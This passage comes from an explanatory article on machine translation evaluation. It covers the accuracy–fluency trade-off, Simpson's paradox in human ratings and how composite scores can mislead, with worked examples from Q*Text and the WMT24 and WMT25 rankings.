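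Blau and Michaeli proved that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, so the doubling in this example is the worst case. A program can always achieve perfect realism within that limit by picking at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged image, in proportion to their probability. Blau and Michaeli also point out that, when the distance is measured by total variation, the best possible judge of whether one item is real or generated is right with probability 1/2 + distance/2. For the system that always writes "female teacher", the distance is 0.98, so the judge would be right 99% of the time.

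With squared error and another standard distance, there is even an exact formula for the curve, which dates from 2021 and appears in *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026). If E is the lowest possible error and G is the distance from real images at which the program with that error ends up, then

lowest error at distance P = E + (G − P)² for P below G, and E otherwise.

With E = 10 and G = 3, the error stays at 10 as long as the permitted distance is 3 or more. Lowering it to 2, 1 and 0 raises the error to 11, 14 and 19, so each step adds more error than the last. Flamich and colleagues have no such formula for translation, and their proof gives no estimate of how severe the trade-off is. They expect it to be mild between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan and stronger between distant ones such as German and Japanese.

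### The experiments on WMT24

Nobody can search through all possible translation systems, so Flamich and colleagues approximated the curve. They had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of every English source in the WMT24 test set. They measured accuracy with chrF in one version and COMET in the other. For naturalness they used log-perplexity, the negative average log-probability per token, under the language model Gemma 2. The standard of ordinary German was a sample of 20,000 news entries, which had a lower log-perplexity than any of the systems, so lower values counted as more natural. For each source they picked the candidate with the highest value of

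accuracy + β × average log-probability,

and repeated this for values of β from 0.0001 to 10,000. Averaging the scores of the chosen candidates gave one point on the curve for each β.

Both curves fell and were concave, which Flamich and colleagues present as confirmation of the theory. But picking candidates by a weighted sum always produces a concave curve, and the curve can't rise because a larger β always leads to choices that are at least as natural and no more accurate. The curves are more useful as a rough guide to what was attainable, though a somewhat optimistic one, since the method uses the reference translation to pick the best candidate separately for every sentence. All the systems submitted to the contest fell below the curves, and those that human raters had judged best were closer to them.

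Flamich and colleagues then replaced the automatic metrics with human judgements. They sorted the errors marked by MQM raters into adequacy errors, such as omissions and mistranslations, and fluency errors, such as bad grammar and awkward style, and plotted every system by its two error scores. Among the weaker systems, the more adequate ones were also more fluent, but among the best systems, the more adequate ones were less fluent, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

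Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, counted how often adequacy and fluency scores rank a pair of translation systems in opposite orders. For English–German in 2024, this happened in 38 of the 136 pairs (28%). In four other test sets from 2023 and 2024, the share was between 26% and 33%. Some of these disagreements probably come from noise in the ratings, but a metric that gives one score per system can agree with only one of the two rankings for each such pair.

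### Why weak systems improve on both

A weak system is far below the trade-off curve, so it can become both more accurate and more natural, for example by fixing garbled words. Once the choice is between the more natural "my teacher" and the more accurate "my female teacher", improving one quality worsens the other. This would explain why developers could improve fluency for years by optimizing BLEU alone, and why optimizing such a metric too far can make translations less natural.

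The opposition between accuracy and fluency among the best systems is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because selecting systems by their total score creates some of that opposition. Systems A, B and C in the first section all average 80, so the more accurate ones have to be less fluent. That would be true even if someone could easily build a system that scored 95 on both.

The Unbabel-Tower70B system shows what can happen near the top. According to Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, it came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but human raters put it in the winning group for only eight. English–Spanish was one of the other three. These are the top five systems there by human score, leaving out the human translator, who came first:

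| System | Automatic score (lower is better) | Human score | Range of possible human ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 2.0 | 93.4 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.9 | 91.9 | 3–4 |
| IOL-Research | 2.3 | 91.4 | 4–7 |
| Mistral-Large | 2.2 | 89.3 | 5–8 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 1.0 | 88.9 | 5–9 |

The automatic score combined MetricX with CometKiwi, the quality estimation version of COMET. Unbabel's system had used COMET to choose among its own candidate translations, and the organisers suspect that it overfitted to the metric. Flamich and colleagues add that the system did well on human adequacy and lost ground on fluency, as the trade-off would predict. The two explanations are compatible. A system can gain real accuracy at the expense of fluency and also profit from the metric's mistakes, and the human ratings alone don't separate the two effects. (The 2025 contest brought another such reversal, which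 has its own section below.)

### Simpson's paradox

Many researchers had come to the opposite view, that accuracy and fluency go together so closely that raters can hardly tell them apart. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain how both views can be right. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds in a whole dataset reverses within its parts. Here the parts are the source sentences, and each has several translations. These are three German versions of "I issued you a refund of the book", with human ratings out of 25:

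| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The first uses "gab" (gave), which is less exact than "issued". The third uses the exact verb, but in a past tense that Germans mostly reserve for formal writing. For this sentence, more accurate translations are less fluent. Across a whole test set, differences in difficulty probably hide this trade-off, because translations of easy sentences tend to be both more accurate and more fluent than translations of hard ones.

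In WMT data, the correlation between human ratings of accuracy and fluency was 0.392 over the whole collection, but it was negative for most individual source sentences. In a second collection, of translations by learners, the overall correlation was −0.085, and it was again negative for most sentences. On each scale, more than half of all translations got the maximum rating, which leaves limited variation to measure.

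Lim and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, based on Bayes' rule. For a fixed source,

p(translation | source) is proportional to p(source | translation) × p(translation).

The first factor on the right represents accuracy and the second represents fluency. If a translator considers only good candidates, whose probabilities on the left are roughly equal, a candidate with twice the fluency must have about half the accuracy. Selecting only good candidates creates this trade-off, as it does for the three systems that all average 80. In their simulations, however, accuracy and fluency were still negatively correlated for most sources when all candidates were included, except in the simplest case.

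Their trade-off appears when comparing translations of one sentence, whereas the one Flamich and colleagues describe appears when comparing whole systems. Both can occur in the same evaluation. Pooling sentences of different difficulty hides the sentence-level trade-off, and pooling systems of different quality hides the system-level one.

### How well the metrics fit the theory

Log-perplexity is a rough stand-in for naturalness. Its average over a system's outputs equals the Kullback–Leibler distance from the language model's distribution plus the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how varied they are. A system can therefore lower its score by becoming less varied. Suppose writers phrase an idea one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time. A system that copies these proportions is perfectly natural and scores 0.67, while one that always uses the first phrasing scores 0.51,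 which looks better.

Flamich and colleagues point out this problem themselves. In their main experiment, they define distance as the difference between the system's average and the average for German news, which would rank these two systems correctly. But two collections of text can have the same average and differ in almost everything else. Lim and colleagues measured the trade-off for each source sentence once with model probabilities and once with human ratings. The two measures were practically uncorrelated (0.003 and 0.022 in their two collections), which is another reason for caution.

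The accuracy side has the opposite problem, because learned metrics already reward fluency. Shayegh and colleagues looked at the pairs of systems on which human adequacy and fluency disagree, and recorded how often each metric preferred the more adequate system. These are averages over five test sets:

| Metric | Preferred the more adequate system |
|---|---|
| Total MQM score | 86% |
| CometKiwi XXL | 78% |
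| BLEU | 71% |
| COMET | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Log-perplexity (Gemma 3) | 38% |

A perfect measure of adequacy would score 100%, and random guessing would score 50%. Guessing could account for much of BLEU's result, since BLEU ranked the better system higher in only 74% of the pairs where adequacy and fluency agreed. MetricX-24 ranked 94% of those pairs correctly, so its score of 64% is more likely to reflect a real mixture of adequacy and fluency.

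The theorem still applies to such mixed metrics, because it covers any distortion. But "accuracy" no longer has its everyday meaning, and the trade-off may be too mild to matter in practice. When Flamich and colleagues plotted automatic metrics against human fluency, the learned metrics kept rising with fluency for much longer than BLEU-like metrics did. They expect this rise to reverse eventually, as the theory requires for a fixed R, but the WMT24 systems don't show where that happens.

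Even the human scores depend on how researchers classify errors. Flamich and colleagues count an inappropriate technical term as a fluency error in English–German but a wrong term as an accuracy error in English–Spanish, where the raters used a different list of categories. Lim and colleagues count all terminology errors as accuracy errors.

### What a single score can still do

The theorem rules out a metric whose best system is both as accurate as possible and perfectly natural. It doesn't rule out using one number to choose a compromise. On a concave curve, every point is the best choice for some value of β in

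accuracy + β × naturalness.

This is because a straight line can touch a concave curve at any point without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives β. Blau and Michaeli trained image programs on such a weighted sum and moved along the curve by changing the weight. A developer who knows how much naturalness matters relative to accuracy can therefore optimize a single score without contradicting the theory.

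But the weight can matter a lot. In the teacher example, each added point of naturalness lowers accuracy by 0.2 points all along the curve. With β = 0.1, the best system always writes "female teacher", while with β = 0.3 it does so only 2% of the time. The winning total alone doesn't show which of these policies produced it. Flamich and colleagues therefore recommend plotting systems on a plane with accuracy on one axis and naturalness on the other, so that users can choose the balance.

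In practice, evaluators often don't know the weight either. The total MQM score agreed with adequacy in 86% of the disputed pairs, even though it simply adds up the penalties for adequacy and fluency errors, because the systems in the pool differed more in adequacy than in fluency. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, tested how much this matters for judging metrics. They reweighted the systems in existing test sets so that differences in fluency counted for more or less, then checked how well several versions of MetricX and COMET agreed with the human ranking. As the balance shifted, the order of the metrics changed repeatedly for Chinese–English in 2023 but hardly at all for English–German in 2024. They picked these two test sets to illustrate the two possible outcomes, so the results don't indicate how common either one is.

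## How averaging sub-scores works and what it conceals

A composite score combines sub-scores for several qualities with a formula that sets the trade-off between them. Its designer has to choose which sub-scores to include, how to put them on a common scale, how much weight to give each, and what kind of mean to take. Each choice can change the ranking even when the sub-scores stay the same.

Economic statisticians have studied these choices for longer than language researchers have, because they use composite scores to rank countries on things like innovation and competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a composite to a mathematical model and says that building one depends more on craft than on agreed scientific rules.

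### Reasons to combine scores

A company choosing a translation system will usually deploy only one, and a developer who automates a search through thousands of decoding settings must give the program a way to decide which of two results is better. Both have to weigh one quality against another. Someone who picks a favourite from a table of metrics is also weighting them, but nobody can check those weights, whereas the weights in a formula are visible and the same every time.

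Averaging can also reduce noise. Suppose four metrics measure the same quality, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The errors partly cancel, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of 2/√4 = 1 point. The benefit is smaller if the errors are positively correlated, as they may be when the metrics use the same reference or similar training data. If the metrics measure different qualities, averaging also cancels real differences between their scores.

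The handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators", who consider a single summary score meaningful and useful for getting attention, and "non-aggregators", who would stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. It endorses neither position, but stresses that whoever builds a composite should make the whole process transparent.

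### Counting one quality twice

Systems A, B and C from the first section scored 90, 80 and 70 for accuracy and 70, 80 and 90 for fluency, so all three averaged 80. If the evaluator adds a second accuracy metric that gives the same scores as the first, A's average rises to (90 + 90 + 70) / 3 = 83.3, B's stays at 80, and C's falls to 76.7. The three metrics have equal weights, so accuracy now has two thirds of the total weight. This double counting can easily happen by accident when someone averages every metric in a popular software package.

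A common remedy is to find highly correlated pairs of sub-scores and drop one, or give both less weight. The OECD warns against doing this mechanically. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they arguably measure different steps in adopting the technology. In translation, accuracy and fluency rise together among weak systems, so they can correlate strongly in a pool of weak and strong systems, but dropping one would hide the differences among the best systems.

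If two metrics both measure accuracy, the evaluator can average them into one accuracy score, then average that score with the fluency score. This reduces noise without giving accuracy extra weight.

### How a poor system can change the winner

Metrics come in different units, so a composite usually needs normalisation, which means rescaling them before they are combined. The most familiar method is min–max normalisation:

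normalised score = (score − lowest score in the pool) / (highest score − lowest score).

The best system on each metric gets 1 and the worst gets 0. In the following example, the composite is the plain average of two normalised metrics, first for A, B and C alone, and then with a fourth system, D, in the pool. (These are new systems, unrelated to the three above.)

| System | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Composite without D | Composite with D |
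|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| C | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 65 | 0.10 | – | 0.13 |

Without D, Metric 2 runs from 0.50 to 0.60, so B's lead of 0.08 over A covers 80% of the range and becomes 0.80 after normalisation. With D, the metric runs from 0.10 to 0.60, and the same lead becomes 0.16. A's lead over B on Metric 1 is 0.50 in both cases. B therefore has the higher average without D, and A has the higher average with D, even though D is worse than both on each metric.

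Standardisation, another common method, subtracts the pool's average from each score and divides by the pool's standard deviation. It doesn't prevent the reversal. B leads A by 0.23 to −0.08 without D in the pool, but adding D puts A ahead by 0.90 to 0.42.

The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the limits in advance, for example at 0 and 100 for Metric 1 and 0 and 1 for Metric 2. A then scores 0.65 and B 0.64, whichever other systems are included. But the choice of limits also affects the result. If nearly all real systems score between 0.50 and 0.60 on Metric 2, a scale from 0 to 1 leaves that metric with little influence. AutoRank, the composite behind the automatic WMT25 ranking in the next section, also has to put different metrics on one scale. Win rates, which a later section covers, avoid the problem of different units because they count only which system scores higher.

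Extreme values distort normalised scores even in a fixed pool. Three texts with perplexities of 5, 15 and 1,000 score 1, 0.99 and 0 after min–max normalisation, with low perplexity counting as good. The average log-probability contains the same information, but normalising it gives 1, 0.79 and 0. On the perplexity scale, the worst text makes the other two look almost identical. The OECD recommends transforming very skewed data before normalising them, commonly done by taking logarithms.

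### Weights and spread

The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", and this includes equal weights. In a weighted average, the weights set how many points gained on one metric make up for a point lost on another.

A metric's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose accuracy ranges from 50 to 90 across the systems and fluency only from 94 to 96. With equal weights, accuracy can move the average by up to 20 points and fluency by up to 1, so the composite ranks them almost entirely by accuracy. An evaluator might want this, since users would hardly notice a small difference in fluency. But someone who reads "50% accuracy, 50% fluency" would probably expect both to affect the ranking equally.

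Min–max normalisation would stretch both metrics to the same range, giving them similar influence. If the two-point spread in fluency is mostly noise, half the composite would then be mostly noise. Whether to normalise metrics that already share a scale therefore depends on whether a one-point difference means about the same on each.

### When a strength should offset a weakness

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the sub-scores divided by their number. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. When the scores are positive and not all equal, the harmonic mean is the lowest of the three.

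| Sub-scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

With the arithmetic mean, a strength fully offsets an equally large weakness. The geometric mean favours balance, and it increases more when a low score improves than when a high score improves by the same amount. For the system with 0.9 and 0.5, raising the lower score by 0.1 adds 0.064 to the geometric mean, while raising the higher score by 0.1 adds only 0.036. The OECD notes that countries with low scores would therefore prefer an arithmetic mean, but that a geometric mean gives them more reason to improve their weak areas.

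Offsetting makes sense when the user can trade one quality for the other. If an editor will correct every translation, the time spent fixing mistranslations adds to the time spent fixing clumsy phrasing, and an arithmetic mean with suitable weights reflects the total editing time. Offsetting makes less sense when one quality is useless without the other. A fluent drug leaflet with the wrong dosage has no value. Even the geometric mean isn't strict enough for that case, since a system scoring 0.9 for fluency and 0.5 for accuracy still beats one scoring 0.65 for both, by 0.67 to 0.65. Requiring every system to reach a minimum accuracy would be safer.

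The result also depends on whether the evaluator applies the mean to each text or to each system. Suppose half of a system's texts score 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for fluency, and the other half score the reverse. The system averages 0.7 on both, so the geometric mean of those averages is 0.70. But each text is unbalanced, so its geometric mean is only 0.63.

### Fleming and Wallace, and a reply

Another argument for the geometric mean comes from computer benchmarking, where engineers often report running times relative to a reference machine. Suppose computer X runs two programs in 20 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs them in 10 and 80. Relative to X, Y's times are 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. Relative to Y, X's times are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace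 (1986) recommended the geometric mean for normalised results because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions like these.

The same property means that when evaluators divide each system's scores by those of a baseline system, the choice of baseline can't affect a ranking by geometric mean. The geometric mean also works without normalisation. In the example with the poor system D, A's raw scores give √(80 × 0.50) = 6.32 and B's give √(70 × 0.58) = 6.37, whether or not D is included. But the geometric mean requires positive scores, which excludes average log-probabilities, and a single zero reduces the composite to zero, as with BLEU.

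Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Someone who has to run both programs once needs 60 seconds on X and 90 on Y, so the two computers aren't equally fast. Smith also gives an example in which three means produce three different rankings. Each program performs 100 million operations, and the speeds are in millions of operations per second:

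| Computer | Speed, program 1 | Speed, program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1,001 s |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 110 s |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 40 s |

Computer 1's arithmetic mean speed is about ten times Computer 3's, although Computer 1 takes 25 times as long to finish the work. Only the harmonic mean gives speeds consistent with the total time, because for equal amounts of work it equals the total number of operations divided by the total time.

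Smith could settle which mean to use because total time provides a standard that doesn't depend on that choice. Text evaluation sometimes has a similar standard, such as the editor's bill, but often doesn't. For example, the sum of a text's diversity and coherence isn't a quantity that anyone needs. In such cases, the choice of mean expresses a preference about how to balance the qualities being scored, and the evaluator should justify it as a preference.

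### Testing and taking apart a composite

The OECD recommends that anyone building a composite score recompute it with different sub-scores, normalisations, weights and types of mean to find out which choices matter. This sensitivity analysis gives readers a range of plausible ranks for each country instead of a single rank.

Among systems A, B and C, B comes first whenever Metric 1 gets between 29% and 62% of the weight. Adding D changes that range to between 7% and 24%, and A wins at any higher weight. Publishing these ranges would show readers that B's win depended on which systems were compared as well as on the weights.

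Even a stable composite can hide differences in the sub-scores, so the handbook also recommends breaking it down into its parts. Its main example is the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations composite of eight indicators. Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, which makes them look similar. But Finland scores 19 for patents and 100 for university enrolment in science and engineering, while Japan scores 100 and 36. The two governments would need very different policies to improve their positions.

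### Q*Text, a composite fitted to human ratings

In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias and colleagues combined diversity, MAUVE and a rescaled version of coherence into a harmonic mean called QText, which has no weights to fit. QText had a correlation of 0.64 with the study's human scores. Human text averaged 87.4 out of 100, just ahead of the best decoding strategy at 85.7, and lost most of its points on coherence.

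*Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* introduced a successor, Q*Text, which replaces MAUVE with perplexity so that it can score individual texts. Garces Arias and colleagues define it as

Q*Text = (w₁M₁P₁ + w₂M₂P₂ + w₃M₃P₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

M₁, M₂ and M₃ are perplexity, coherence and diversity after min–max normalisation, with perplexity reversed so that higher is better. Each w is a weight, and each P is a Gaussian penalty,

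P = exp(−α × (M − μ)²).

The penalty factor is 1 when the metric is exactly at its target μ and falls towards 0 on both sides, more steeply if α is large. With three metrics, this makes nine parameters. Garces Arias and colleagues chose them to maximise the rank correlation with the human ratings from *Decoding Decoded*:

| Sub-score | Weight w | Target μ | Penalty strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.586 | 0.458 | 2.579 |
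| Coherence | 0.834 | 0.000 | 1.496 |
| Diversity | 3.853 | 0.854 | 7.370 |

Diversity gets 73% of the total weight. A normalised diversity of 0.93 contributes 0.89 before weighting, 0.5 contributes 0.20, and 0.2 contributes only 0.01, so repetitive text scores badly. Because of the penalties, the coherence term peaks at a normalised coherence of 0.58 and then declines, so a text can beat another on all three metrics and still get a lower composite score. Penalising high coherence is partly sensible, because extremely predictable text is usually repetitive.

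Perplexity and coherence both measure predictability, so the formula counts it twice. The overlap also makes their separate weights hard to interpret, because fitting the formula can shift weight from one to the other without changing the scores much.

Garces Arias and colleagues illustrate Q*Text with nine continuations of a sentence about the career of an officer named Headlam. These are six of them:

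| Continuation | Q*Text | What it is like |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 87.33 | Later posts in Headlam's career |
| GPT2-XL, contrastive search (α = 0.6, k = 5) | 86.69 | A career in the US military |
| Mistral, contrastive search (α = 0.4, k = 10) | 81.62 | A career in the army in Malaya and the Far East |
| Falcon 2, contrastive search (α = 0.8, k = 1) | 68.44 | A career in the British Army |
| GPT2-XL, contrastive search (α = 1.0, k = 20) | 0.02 | Mostly invented words |
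| Llama 3, beam search (w = 3) | 0.02 | The same sentence with new dates and battalions |

The last two texts have the same score but opposite faults. A developer would want to make one more predictable and the other less repetitive, but can't tell from Q*Text alone which is which. The score also depends on which sub-scores are included. In the second row, GPT2-XL's account of Headlam's life has little in common with the human one, but it scores almost as high because none of the three metrics measures factual accuracy. Garces Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a single score may obscure important trade-offs between the metrics, and that their normalisation limits and penalties may not suit other settings.

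### What the fit shows

The fitted formula reached a rank correlation of 0.5545 with the human ratings. According to the appendix, the fitting program changes the parameters at random, computes Q*Text for the rated texts, and keeps the values that give the highest correlation. The appendix doesn't mention held-out ratings. The 0.5545 therefore measures how well the formula fits the ratings used to choose its parameters, and the correlation with new ratings would probably be lower.

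It is hard to guess how much lower. Nine parameters aren't many for the 117 continuations that people ranked, but those continuations come from only three prompts, and texts for the same prompt have a lot in common. A better test would fit the parameters on two prompts, measure the correlation on the third, and repeat this for each prompt in turn. The Headlam examples aren't an independent check, because the Headlam sentence is one of the three prompts. Another useful test, which the OECD suggests, is to draw 10,000 random sets of weights and record how much a composite's correlation with an outside variable changes. If most sets gave a correlation close to 0.5545, the fitted weights would mean little.

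The fitted weights are open to some doubt. Garces Arias and colleagues interpret the large weight on diversity as evidence that lexical variety best predicts human preferences in their data. But in *Decoding Decoded*, diversity alone had no significant correlation with the human scores. QText, without fitted weights, had reached a correlation of 0.64. That was a different kind of correlation and included MAUVE, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that fitting helped.

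The published parameters also don't reproduce the published scores. With these values, the three terms add up to at most 0.77, or 77 out of 100, yet several of the Headlam texts score above 80. The parameters would also score nonsense too highly. A text with the maximum diversity and the worst possible perplexity and coherence would get 3.853 × 0.855 / 5.273 = 0.62, or 62 out of 100, whereas GPT2-XL's invented words got 0.02. Garces Arias and colleagues may have computed the sample scores with other parameters or rescaled them afterwards.

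Garces Arias and colleagues write that Q*Text favours contrastive search with moderate settings, but in their appendix's counts, contrastive search with k = 1 produced the top-scoring text for about 72% of the 5,261 prompts. With k = 1, the method has only one candidate for each token, so it is the same as greedy decoding. In *Decoding Decoded*, these settings had an average diversity of about 10 out of 100, which the fitted formula should penalise heavily. The counts may come from mislabelled data or from a different version of the formula. Rankings based on Q*Text deserve caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

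The later study by Garcés Arias (2026) comes closer to a held-out test because it used different texts and ratings. Q*Text matched those ratings better than diversity alone did, but the pool contained no varied nonsense, which the published parameters would overrate.

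## When systems are trained on the metrics that rank them: WMT25

A composite score can also mislead when developers optimise their systems for the metrics it contains. At WMT25, the 2025 translation contest, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in nearly every automatic ranking but did much worse with human raters. They gave its translations from English into Egyptian Arabic 3.2 points out of 100.

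The contest compared 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 that the organisers added, which was too many for people to rate. The organisers therefore ranked them first with a composite called AutoRank and sent about 18 systems per language pair to the raters. For the others, the AutoRank position became the official result.

### How AutoRank works

For most language pairs, AutoRank combines five metrics from three families. Two are LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which rate each translation without a reference. Two are learned metrics that use a reference, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL. The fifth is the quality estimation metric CometKiwi-XL. According to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the mixture should balance the families' weaknesses. Metrics that use a reference usually agree better with human judgments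 when the reference is good, while metrics that don't use one are unaffected when it is bad.

Each metric first gives every system a score, the average over all paragraphs. AutoRank then puts the metrics on a common scale:

scaled score = (score − median score) / (highest score − 25th percentile).

The 25th percentile is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. It replaces the lowest score in min–max normalisation, which limits the distortion from very bad systems. Subtracting the median makes the numbers easier to read but can't change the ranking, because it shifts every system's average by the same amount.

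AutoRank then averages the five scaled scores with equal weights. The two LLM judges therefore have 40% of the weight, and the two COMET-family metrics, XCOMET and CometKiwi, have another 40%. Finally, AutoRank rescales the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets N, the number of systems.

The exceptions are Bhojpuri and Maasai. Nobody had established that the learned metrics work for these languages, so the organisers used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

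### The calculation for English–Egyptian Arabic

The following scores come from *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, which lists 37 systems for this language pair. Higher is better on every metric, including MetricX, which the organisers report as a negative number.

| Metric | 25th percentile | Median | Highest | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
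| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.552 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Command A as judge | 58.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 56.1 | 64.1 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| MetricX | −9.9 | −8.5 | −5.7 | −5.7 | −7.6 | −7.8 |
| XCOMET | 0.220 | 0.247 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.265 |

On CometKiwi, for example, Shy-hunyuan-MT gets (0.658 − 0.552) / (0.658 − 0.526) = 0.80. The other scaled scores follow in the same way:

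| | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| Command A as judge | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| MetricX | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| XCOMET | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Published AutoRank (lower is better) | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Human score (out of 100) | 3.2 | 60.6 | 77.0 |

The weakest system, Mistral-7B, averages −1.68 and gets an AutoRank of 37. Gemini's average converts to 1 + 36 × (0.62 − 0.32) / (0.62 + 1.68) = 5.7, close to the published 5.6. The difference probably comes from rounding. AutoRank is a rescaled average rather than a position in the ranking. Gemini was eighth and GPT-4.1 tenth.

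Both LLM judges scored Gemini higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, but the other three metrics outvoted them. Gemini leads by 0.24 on the average of the two judges and trails by 0.66 on the average of the other three. If w is the judges' share of the weight, Gemini overtakes Shy-hunyuan-MT only when

w × 0.24 > (1 − w) × 0.66,

which requires w to be above 73%. The judges had 40%. The scaling made no difference to who won, since min–max normalisation would also have put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini, by 0.95 to 0.81.

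The human scores are in almost the opposite order. GPT-4.1 came close to the human translator, who got 78.5, while the four systems with the best AutoRank scored between 1.4 and 3.7. Rater noise can't explain this. Three people rated the Arabic translations, and their scores on the texts they all rated had an average correlation of 0.96, the highest Kocmi and colleagues report for any language pair.

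### The wrong kind of Arabic

Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic, which people in Egypt speak, often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language of the Arab world. They don't list which systems did so, but this mistake would explain why nine of the 18 machine systems that people rated scored below 4 while six scored above 50.

Quality estimation metrics would probably miss the error because their input usually doesn't specify the target language. In the published table, CometKiwi even ranked every system with a human score below 4 (CometKiwi score at least 0.588) above every system with a human score above 50 (at most 0.573). Perhaps it was trained on data in which good Arabic was nearly always Standard Arabic.

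The prompt for the LLM judges named the target language, and GPT-4.1 as judge rated five of the six good systems above all nine bad ones. But it penalized the bad systems much too little. It gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, compared with a human score of 3.2, and gave its own translations 84.1, compared with a human score of 77.0. Command A as judge gave its highest score, 80.0, to Algharb, which also had a human score of 3.2.

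The organisers had tested whether the metrics could detect a cruder mistake, copying the source text instead of translating it. CometKiwi did fairly well, with an average score of 0.55 for the reference translations and 0.23 for untranslated source text. A translation into a closely related language variety is harder to detect, since its meaning may be correct.

How heavily to penalise the error is partly a matter of opinion. Most educated Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic, so a company translating a manual might accept a text that the raters considered worthless. The Arabic raters agreed with one another, but the Serbian raters penalised a similar mistake inconsistently. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, and the task asked for Cyrillic. When systems used Latin script, raters often marked every word as an error and then gave the text anything from 10 to 90 points.

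### Training on related metrics

The dialect problem explains why so many systems failed, but not why Shy-hunyuan-MT had the best AutoRank among them. Raters also scored AyaExpanse-8B and CommandR7B below 4, but those systems had worse AutoRanks, 9.7 and 11.3.

The likely reason is how its developers trained it. In *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe combining learning from the translations of several large language models with reinforcement learning. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reinforcement learning used a method called GRPO. The model writes several translations of the same text, metrics score them, and the training makes those with above-average scores more likely.

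The metrics in this case were XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA. XCOMET-XXL is a larger version of the XCOMET-XL in AutoRank, and GEMBA, here run with DeepSeek V3, is the prompt-based method behind AutoRank's two LLM judges. If these metrics don't penalise Modern Standard Arabic, training on them won't steer the model away from it. Shy-hunyuan-MT's largest scaled score in the Arabic table is on XCOMET, where it got 0.388 and the next best system got 0.345. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody has trained the same model without the metrics and compared the two. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training "may" account for the discrepancy. They add that other systems also fell in the human ranking, and that at least some of those had used metrics in training or to choose among candidate translations, as Unbabel-Tower70B had the year before.

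### Results across the contest

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human raters covered 16 pairs. Among the machine systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top cluster for 14 and Shy-hunyuan-MT for only three (Czech–Ukrainian, English–Italian and English–Korean).

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place among machine systems |
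|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean (MQM) | −2.5 | −2.7 | 1st |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 | 83.8 | 2nd |
| English–Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2nd |
| English–Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| English–Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
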